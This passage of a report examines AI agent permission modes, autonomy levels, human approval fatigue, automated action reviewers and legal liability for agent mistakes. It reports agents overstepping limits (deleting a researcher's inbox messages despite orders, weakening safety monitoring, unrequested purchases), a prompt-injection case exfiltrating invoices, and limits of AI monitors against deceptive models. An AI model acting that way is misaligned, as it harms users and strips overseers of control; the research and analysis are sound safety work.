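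Zhou and Zhang recommend that future tests examine both what an agent did and what unauthorised actions it could have taken. In the travel example, suppose researchers run the sub-agent 100 times with the $800 token, and it books a room under $300 every time. A test of behaviour alone would give it a perfect score, even though the token would have permitted the $700 booking in every run.

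## What an agent may do without asking, and how that limit shifts

A token limits what an agent can do. Within that limit, the product's designers still have to decide which actions the agent takes immediately and which wait for a person's approval. For example, the traveller's agent might search for rooms freely but have to ask before paying for one.

The limit on what an agent may do without asking is much easier to change than a token standard, because a user can often change it with a keystroke. Most of the evidence on where the limit is comes from coding agents, because programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale.

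### Ways to set the boundary

| Method | In the hotel booking | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of each action | The agent asks before every search, message and payment | Many requests, most of them harmless |
| Approval of a plan | The traveller approves "compare ten hotels, then book the best one under $300" | The plan may leave out something important, or the agent may depart from it |
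| List of allowed tools | Searching runs freely, paying needs approval, and the agent may never cancel a booking | One tool can do many different things |
| Spending cap | The agent may spend up to $300 without asking | It doesn't cover harm that costs no money |
| Isolated environment | The agent tries out changes on a copy of the traveller's calendar | The agent has to leave it to book a real room |

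A *permission mode* sets several permissions at once. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, asks before most actions in one mode, edits project files without asking in another, and can only research and propose a plan in a third. The loosest mode skips nearly all checks.

As with the sub-agent's $300 limit, telling the model about a limit is not enough to enforce it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Anthropic says that the Claude Code program enforces the permission rules and that instructions to the model can't change them.

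A list of allowed tools can permit more than the user realises. A programmer who is tired of approving small Python scripts might allow every command that begins with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program it can write. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had done this.

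An agent can act without asking inside an isolated environment, or *sandbox*, because the sandbox limits what its mistakes can affect. Wei (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, studied 70 public agent projects and found that intermediate isolation was common but high-assurance auditing was rare.

Products often combine several methods. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific workflows. Its agents can read logs and edit the user's project files without asking. At the "approve" setting, an agent must ask before editing files elsewhere in the user's home directory, because it could otherwise rewrite its own permission settings. It must also ask before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off requests for routine commands.

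Approving a plan replaces many small questions with one larger one, which people seem to take more seriously. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Some of the plan rejections probably had nothing to do with safety, since a programmer may want a better design. In another coding system, engineers approved 82% of plans, according to *Waypoint* (2026), which cautions that approval doesn't show how carefully anyone read the plan, and that people sometimes saved effort when reviewing the code by assuming the agent had followed the plan.

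### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents into five levels by the role they leave to the user. The table applies these levels to the hotel booking.

| Level | User's role | In the hotel booking | Tasks it suits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | The traveller runs the search, and the agent summarises reviews on request | High-stakes work that needs expertise |
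| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the traveller can take over at any point | Tasks the agent can't do reliably, or that the user wants to learn |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads the search and asks what kind of hotel the traveller likes | Long tasks that depend on the user's knowledge or preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent picks a room and asks for confirmation before paying | Many small decisions with low stakes |
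| 5 | Observer | The agent books the room, and the traveller can only watch or shut it down | Closed test environments, or work that human involvement would make worse |

Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so the same model with the same tools could work at any of the five levels. Engineers have used similar scales for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five-level scale to help companies sort their agents by risk, traces the idea to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely.

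The scale describes the role a product is designed to give its user, which may differ from what the user does. Feng and colleagues worry that users at level 4 will lose interest and approve requests without thinking. If that happens, the agent is hardly under more control than one at level 5.

### The defaults of two coding agents

In early 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed its settings. Anthropic then introduced *auto mode*, in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user, as an optional research preview (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on several individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Permission modes* now lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records the same default as of 12 November.

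Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also offers automated review, but the user is still the default reviewer, according to OpenAI's documentation. Codex's starting limits rely more on isolation. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox that usually confines the agent to the current project, with network access off.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs without review | Most file reading, and edits in the project folder | Reading files, and edits and commands inside the sandbox |
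| Who reviews other actions | A second AI model | The user |
| Internet access | Subject to the second model's review | Off until the user approves it |
| Loosest setting | Skips nearly all checks | No sandbox and no approval requests |

In two situations, Claude Code still starts in the mode that asks for approval: when another program runs it without a person present, and when an organisation uses the configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. If nobody is present to answer, it refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for approval in advance.

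Auto mode's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to make a bad decision, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain planted text. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version of the tool's action reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, it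 treated one user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

A user can also state a limit in conversation, such as telling Claude Code not to push code to the shared repository, and auto mode's reviewer will block actions that would break it. But in a long session, Claude Code may shorten the conversation and lose the message that stated the limit, so Anthropic recommends a written rule for any limit that must hold.

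### How users loosen the limit

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied what users did while approval of each action was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned off all approval requests in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it next stops.)

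Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. This is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions probably liked and trusted the agent more than those who gave up early.

Turns at the 99.9th percentile also grew longer between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Among agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with only 67% in complex ones. People therefore seem to supervise individual steps less in complex tasks, where the work is harder to check.

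By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule letting the agent run some commands without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips nearly all checks. Trębacz and colleagues found one configuration file at OpenAI that always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with no restrictions.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions had run on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command without making its effect clear. Some reports involved both problems.

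### Do people notice a harmful request?

NIST warns that agents that ask too often train people to click "allow" without thinking. It compares this to attackers sending someone repeated login notifications until they approve one. Careless approval also makes the log misleading, because it shows that a person authorised an action they never considered. As an alternative, NIST mentions "flight plans", which a person approves before the agent begins.

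Approval rates alone can't show whether people are approving requests out of habit. Claude Code users approved 93% of requests in one Anthropic analysis and 97% in a later one, but if only one request in 100 is harmful, a perfectly attentive person would approve 99%. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that repeated approval may also reflect fatigue rather than a real preference. To tell attention from habit, researchers have to insert requests that people should refuse.

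In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one approval request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked the same command in 937 cases (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

The decline fits NIST's warning. The low starting point is harder to interpret because the testers worked in an artificial environment and had none of their own code to lose. A programmer protecting a real company's database might be more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the agent and had decided to change the default.

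Yan had 113 people who don't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to allow or deny every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the request. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

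The group that wrote its own rules stopped the fewest excessive actions. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups. Of the 148 excessive actions that ran in this group, participants approved 133 at the time.

These figures may overstate the failure. In the rule-writing group, all 31 people who were asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm the flight did so, and many travellers would welcome such a call. No real money was at stake, and Yan added some participants to that group after random assignment had ended. Still, the experiment gives little reason to think that writing rules makes people more careful when the agent asks for approval.

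An approval request can also leave out the information that would show an action is harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. Planted text leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so an ordinary approval request gives the user no reason to refuse.

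They tested four displays with 80 volunteers, who each judged six safe and six unsafe requests:

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The above, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
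| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information was clearly associated with better decisions, but participants also took about twice as long and reported a heavier workload. It is less certain that the last display was better than the full log, because the 95% interval for the estimated difference of 7.9 percentage points includes zero.

Approval rates across the three experiments aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that experiments with many unsafe requests may make people look more reliable than they are. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, which gave participants a reason to stay suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to real use, and 86% of them approved it.

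### One hundred requests or five

The number of approval requests can affect whether a user catches a harmful one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent would ask for approval 100 times a day if it asked about everything, and that one of those actions is harmful. Its user notices a harmful request 90% of the time under a light load but 30% of the time under a heavy one. The agent could instead ask only about the five most costly or irreversible actions.

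| | 100 requests a day | Five requests a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of noticing the harmful request | 30% | 90% |
| Harmful actions stopped in 100 days | 30 | 90 |
| Harmful actions that go ahead | 70 | 10 |
| Time spent reviewing each day | 27 minutes | 3 minutes |

The times are based on Hossain and colleagues' medians for the short description and for the display that states the consequence. An agent that asks less often can show more detail each time and still save 24 minutes a day.

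The second column assumes that the harmful action is always among the five. If the product selects it with probability *q*, the user stops 0.9*q* of harmful actions, so even imperfect selection beats 30% whenever *q* is above one third. At *q* = 0.8, the user stops 72 harmful actions in 100 days and misses eight. The other 20 go ahead without anyone seeing them, which makes selection mistakes harder to discover.

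The assumed 90% is probably too high. At the rates for Anthropic's testers (17% early in a session and 5% later), five well-chosen requests would stop 17 harmful actions in 100 days, and 100 requests would stop five. Fewer requests would still be better, but most of the harmful actions would go ahead either way. Yan's results also raise doubts about how much the number of requests matters in short sessions, since people who saw ten requests approved slightly more excessive actions than people who saw 18. To do much better, a product would have to make requests clearer or block some actions without relying on the user.

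### When to give an agent more freedom

Frequent approval requests take time and can lead people to work with no protection at all. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how automated review could reduce these requests, using 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them, and the other 720 would have needed the user's approval under manual review. Automated review let 713 of those go ahead. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the remaining seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

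Automated review may also prevent more harm than a tired human reviewer does. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. But users chose their own mode, so neither comparison isolates the effect of auto mode. People might prefer manual approval for riskier work, which would make manual approval look more dangerous than it is.

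In a test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack agents with planted text, and none succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. With no checks, 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models, so auto mode had little to prevent. Automated review made a bigger difference for an OpenAI model in Codex, reducing successful attacks from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

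Anthropic argues from its usage data that lawmakers should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require approval of every action. This approach works well for much of software development, where a programmer can test the result and restore an earlier version, but less well for a non-refundable payment or an email, which the agent may complete before the user intervenes.

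Narrow defaults also protect people with no experience of what can go wrong, and outsiders who never agreed to the risk. When an agent removed a customer from the Australian gym's waiting list, that customer had no chance to watch or interrupt it. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands, and that the reviewer can't reliably catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

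The evidence supports giving agents wide autonomy over work that is easy to check and undo, such as comparing hotels, drafting messages or writing code in a sandbox. It also supports having them ask before they spend significant money, contact other people, delete the only copy of something or expand their own permissions. Irreversible actions seem to be uncommon. Anthropic's model classified 0.8% of 998,481 agent actions as irreversible, but almost half of the sample came from software engineering, and the share may be higher in other fields.

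Designers can also change the action so that it needs less supervision. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, trial runs and recycle bins where the task permits them. The traveller's agent could search freely, reserve a refundable room for up to $300, and ask only before making the booking non-refundable. If the traveller refuses, the agent needs to know whether they dislike this room or never want a non-refundable one. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends letting users say which they mean, which would save the traveller from answering the same question for the next hotel.

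## Who is legally responsible for what an agent does

Once an agent has paid for a non-refundable room, somebody has to bear the loss. Most of the relevant law predates AI agents, so it has to be extended to cover them. The most prominent court case about agents so far concerns an earlier step, whether a company's agent may access a website whose owner objects.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose optional AI assistant can shop through a customer's Amazon account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the shop. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Perplexity declined to give the assistant a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

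PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that bypassed it. Amazon sued in November. It argued in a public statement that shopping agents should operate openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Perplexity replied, in a filing quoted by Courthouse News, that Amazon really objected to customers who can't see its advertisements and to a competitor for its own AI tools.

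Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a claimant under the federal law must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or by exceeding it, obtained information that way, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

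On 9 March 2026, a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The judge followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which let a website shut out another company even if users had voluntarily given that company their passwords, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Amazon's refusal of access therefore outweighed its customers' permission. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the injunction on the day it was due to start, so it never took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

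The appeal judges struggled to find a suitable comparison. According to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia, one judge suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key that it then used to enter Amazon's computers, and another asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

On 4 August they ruled for Perplexity. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how the court traced the path of the data:

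1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions, such as which button to press.
4. The assistant carries them out in the user's browser.

Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers directly. The court also rejected the argument that Perplexity had accessed them through the assistant. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person. The assistant is a tool, "however advanced", so the person who accessed Amazon's computers was the user.

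The court added that the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, so judges should resolve doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading could have made its own customers criminals for helping Perplexity get in. The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including its evidence about security. After the hearing, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Bristows' *Agentic AI* raises the question of whether the judges would have seen the security risk differently if the hack had happened first.

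### The limits of the ruling

The Ninth Circuit's decision is narrow and does not give users a general right to send agents to any site. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court as saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for the assistant's actions, and in a footnote it preserved Amazon's right to regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

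The result could also be different if an agent runs on its developer's servers and contacts the shop from there, because the developer is then more likely to be the one accessing the shop's website. Cooley adds that a company with more control over its agent might be at greater risk. Developers therefore have a legal reason to run agents through the customer's own browser and login. That arrangement often gives the website the least information about who acted, so the ruling could encourage the borrowed logins that NIST wants people to abandon.

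The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief against Amazon's reading of the law, welcomed the decision as a win for user control and for journalists and researchers who study online platforms. In comments added to McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon might instead bring claims against users, if they are the ones accessing Amazon. That would be unpopular with customers, but the court's reasoning doesn't rule it out.

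On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction, so the lawsuit went back to the district court.

Amazon filed an amended complaint there on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The accusation could matter if it changes the account of how the data travelled, since the August ruling depends on that account. The same week, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and told its users that unauthorised agents violate the Conditions of Use that customers have accepted. Constantin notes that both moves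 rely on contract law rather than hacking law.

A contract claim can succeed where a hacking claim has failed. LinkedIn lost an appeal under the CFAA against hiQ, a company that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. But a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban, according to Ropes & Gray. To win a contract claim, Amazon must show that an agreement existed, that the defendant broke it, and that the breach caused a loss. That is easiest to show against a customer who accepted the terms. Against Perplexity, Amazon must show that the company itself accepted them, or use another claim, such as wrongful interference with Amazon's customer contracts.

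### Access and loss

Suppose a Comet user asks for a $30 kettle and the assistant orders a $300 coffee machine. The August ruling treats the user as the one who accessed Amazon's website, but it doesn't settle whether the user has to pay for the coffee machine or whether Perplexity designed the assistant carelessly.

Calling an agent a tool doesn't determine who is legally responsible for what it does. A car is a tool under its driver's control, but the manufacturer may still have to pay if the brakes fail. In the case of the $700 hotel room, the dispute between the traveller and the hotel begins with the contract. Hacking law would hardly come up between them, because the hotel was happy to take the booking.

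For the rest of this section, suppose that a travel company deploys both the main agent and the sub-agent, using a model from another developer.

### Contracts made by software

American law has dealt with contracts made by computers since 1999, when a national commission drafted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 states have adopted this model law. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* names New York as the exception and notes that a federal electronic-signatures law also applies.

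The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing it. In Minnesota's version, the section *Automated Transactions* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes) provides that two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew the terms. The drafters mainly had in mind ordering systems, such as a factory computer that reorders parts when stock runs low. Their commentary treats the program as a tool whose user is responsible for the results, much as the Ninth Circuit did 27 years later. They also foresaw programs that could learn and rewrite their own instructions, and left courts to adapt the definition if such programs were developed.

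The hotel would have to show that the booking was the traveller's act and that the ordinary elements of a contract were present. It could use the login, the card and any security checks as evidence of the traveller's act. The traveller could then argue that there was a mistake. UETA lets people cancel if they make an error while dealing with someone else's program, such as typing 11 nights instead of 1, and the program gave them no chance to correct it. They must report the error promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. This rule doesn't fit the traveller well, since the error came from the traveller's own side.

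The general law of mistake is more promising, but only in some cases. When only one side is mistaken, American courts may cancel the contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. A hotel that charged $700 had reason to know if it had received a signed $300 limit, but not if it had seen only a valid card.

A Singapore case shows how hard it is to decide what a party "knew" when programs do the trading. In 2017, a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine led another company, B2C2, to sell through its trading program at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. In 2020, Singapore's highest court ruled for B2C2. It considered what B2C2's programmer knew, and found that he had not expected to exploit anyone's mistake. That approach suits a program that follows fixed rules, but works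 less well for a model whose developer can't predict what it will do on a particular web page.

### The law of human agents

For centuries, people (principals) have used other people (agents) to make contracts, and the law distinguishes two kinds of authority. An agent has *actual authority* to do what the principal's words or conduct reasonably lead the agent to believe is allowed. The agent has *apparent authority* to do what the principal's conduct reasonably leads an outsider to believe is allowed.

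If a human assistant with a secret $300 limit had booked the $700 room, the hotel would need to show apparent authority. It would probably succeed if the traveller had given the assistant a card and an account that worked for larger amounts. The traveller would then have to pay the hotel, but could claim the loss from the assistant for disobeying instructions.

The second step fails with software because a program has no money and owes no duties. Under the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of agency law, an influential guide for judges, a computer program can't be a legal agent and is an instrument of whoever uses it. The traveller would instead need a claim against a person or company. The travel company might be the traveller's legal agent, as a traditional travel agency can be, with duties to follow instructions and take care. Whether an AI company has taken on that role depends on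 what it promised and how it behaves.

Under agency law, a principal who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised contract can become bound by it, which lawyers call *ratification*. Sleeping in the $700 room could therefore weaken the traveller's argument that nobody had authorised the booking.

Employers must also pay for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. This rule protects strangers who had no contract with anyone, such as the customer whom an AI assistant removed from a gym's waiting list. Courts would have to extend the rule to treat a company's AI agent as its employee. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed something close to this in 2024. They argue that because AI systems have no intentions, the law should judge the people who use them by what a reasonable person would have done.

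### Negligence

In a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard, and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. The traveller's best evidence against the travel company is that the agent's credential allowed $800 when the instruction was for $300. Prompt injection is a well-known attack, and a narrower credential would have stopped this payment.

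A formula from the American judge Learned Hand, who also wrote the tugboat radio decision, gives a rough way to think about the standard. Failing to take a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that issuing a separate $300 credential costs the company two cents per booking and would prevent a $400 loss. If planted text causes such a loss in one booking in 10,000, the expected loss is four cents, and the company should have paid for the precaution. At one in 100,000, the expected loss is 0.4 cents and the omission looks reasonable. Courts rarely have figures this exact, but published attack rates and incident reports could help to estimate P.

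A bigger obstacle is that American courts often refuse to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, particularly where a contract already governs the relationship. The traveller lost money but was not injured and had no property damaged. Negligence is therefore more useful when an agent's actions lead to physical harm.

One exception covers careless false statements, and a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia applied it in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. After his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt bought full-price tickets because the airline's chatbot told him he could claim the bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy didn't allow. He had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the statement was false and careless, and that he had reasonably relied on it and lost money. The tribunal awarded him about C$650 in damages. Its decision doesn't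 bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that the airline ran itself.

In California, a law known as AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The claimant must still prove everything else, and the defendant can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else was partly at fault. The travel company could, for example, blame the attacker or the model's developer.

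### Defective products

In a product liability claim, the claimant usually has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused an injury or damaged property. The manufacturer may be liable even if nobody can prove it was careless. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In an early ruling in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide, but did not decide whether the company was liable.

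The European Union has settled the point. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software and AI systems. Free and open-source software that someone supplies outside a business is exempt. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

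- A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses.
- A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely.
- A company can't reduce its liability because a third party, such as an attacker, also contributed to the damage.
- A company can't exclude this liability in its terms.

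Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for professional purposes. If an agent with a security flaw deleted the only copies of a family's photographs, the family could claim for the lost data. The traveller who overpaid for a hotel room could not claim, because the loss was purely financial.

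The EU AI Act places duties on companies that develop and deploy AI systems, and regulators can fine those that break the rules, but it gives an injured person no general right to compensation. Its strictest duties apply to listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. An ordinary hotel-booking agent is not on the list, so the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone those duties hardly affects the traveller. The Act can still help a claimant indirectly, because a court can presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The Commission also proposed a directive to make negligence claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

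### Terms that shift the loss

A company can use its terms of service to decide in advance who pays for an agent's mistakes, as Target did for its shopping assistant. In an October 2025 letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for data security.

To rely on such a term, the company must show that the customer accepted it and that it covers what happened. A term about "mistakes" may not clearly cover an attacker's instructions. American courts can refuse to enforce extremely one-sided terms, especially if the company buried them in small print. In the EU, an unfair standard term doesn't bind a consumer.

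Terms also generally bind only the people who agree to them. The gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list had no contract with the assistant's developer, so a disclaimer in the user's contract shouldn't defeat that customer's claim. And a shop's terms can't remove the rights a cardholder has by law against their bank.

Companies can still often shift losses to customers. Few people will hire a lawyer over $400, so a term that a court might refuse to enforce can deter claims if customers believe it.

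### Purchases by card

In the United States, a consumer's most useful protection is often credit-card law. A cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, and the issuing bank has to prove that a use was authorised. The law defines unauthorised use as use by someone other than the cardholder, without actual, implied or apparent authority, from which the cardholder gets no benefit.

This protects the traveller if a thief copies the card number, but much less if the traveller gave the card to an agent that spent too much. The hotel example is similar to a 1991 case, *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems*. A company let a pilot buy fuel with its credit card, but only for certain flights. He charged about $89,000 of fuel for other flights. The appeals court held the company responsible, because it had given him the card and the fuel sellers had no way to know about the restriction.

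The same reasoning would probably leave the traveller with the full $700 bill if the $300 limit existed only in the sub-agent's instructions. The tool theory gives the same result more directly, since a purchase made with the cardholder's own tool is arguably the cardholder's own purchase. The traveller's best reply is that the attacker really used the card and had no authority of any kind. This argument would treat planted text like a virus that takes over someone's computer and spends their money. It is reasonable, but no settled rule supports it yet, and the traveller would weaken it by staying in the room.

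Debit cards are riskier. Under federal rules, a payment does not count as "unauthorised" if the customer gave the card or login to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Under the official commentary, this applies even when the person exceeds the authority they were given. Nobody has settled whether a software agent counts as a "person" here. If it does, a traveller who gives an agent a debit card is responsible for its overspending until they tell the bank to stop accepting its payments.

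In Britain and the EU, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. The bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, though in some cases the customer bears up to £35 or €50 of the loss. A bank might argue that giving an agent the login was grossly negligent. A signed mandate with a maximum of $300 would be strong evidence that the traveller had not consented to $700, at least if the bank received the mandate.

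Card networks have their own rules for dividing fraud losses between banks and merchants. For an online purchase, the merchant usually bears the loss unless the bank has verified the cardholder, in which case the bank usually does. These rules do little to settle who bears the loss when a purchase counts as authorised but was a mistake.

### The $700 room under each set of rules

The table assumes that American law applies, apart from the EU directive on products, and that the hotel is honest and saw only a valid card. Whoever planted the text would be liable for fraud under almost any legal system, but the traveller may never find them.

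| Route | Who pays first | Who can recover from whom | What evidence decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electronic-transactions law | Traveller | Traveller from the hotel, if the hotel had reason to know of the mistake | Whether the $300 limit reached the hotel |
| Law of human agents | Traveller | Traveller from the travel company, if it had taken on an agent's duties | What the hotel could see, and what the company promised |
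| Negligence | Traveller | Traveller from the travel company or developer, if the court allows a claim for financial loss | The $800 credential, the known risk, and the cost of a tighter limit |
| EU product liability | Traveller | Nobody, because the loss is purely financial | The type of loss |
| Terms of service | Usually the traveller | Traveller from the travel company, if its disclaimer is unenforceable | The wording, and how the traveller accepted it |
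| Credit-card rules | Card issuer above $50 if the use was unauthorised, otherwise the traveller | Issuer from the hotel, if network rules allow it | Who had authority, and whether the traveller benefited |

The traveller pays first under nearly every rule because the hotel already has the money. To get it back, the traveller would have to show what happened inside systems that other companies run. The traveller's most promising claim is against the travel company, which issued the $800 credential, but that claim depends heavily on their contract.

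Several of these answers would change if a different credential had carried the signed $300 limit to the hotel and the card issuer. Neither could then easily claim that the booking looked authorised. The delegation records described earlier would be useful as legal evidence, even if a faulty check had let the payment through.

### Making the deployer pay

One proposal is to make the deployer responsible for whatever its agents do, as an employer is for its staff. The deployer chooses the agent's tasks, credentials and approval settings, and earns money from the service. It is also usually easier to find than an attacker or the model's developer. In the hotel case, the travel company could easily have prevented the loss by issuing a credential with a $300 limit. Having to pay for such losses would give it a reason to set such limits, just as liability gave American banks a reason to investigate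 disputed cash withdrawals.

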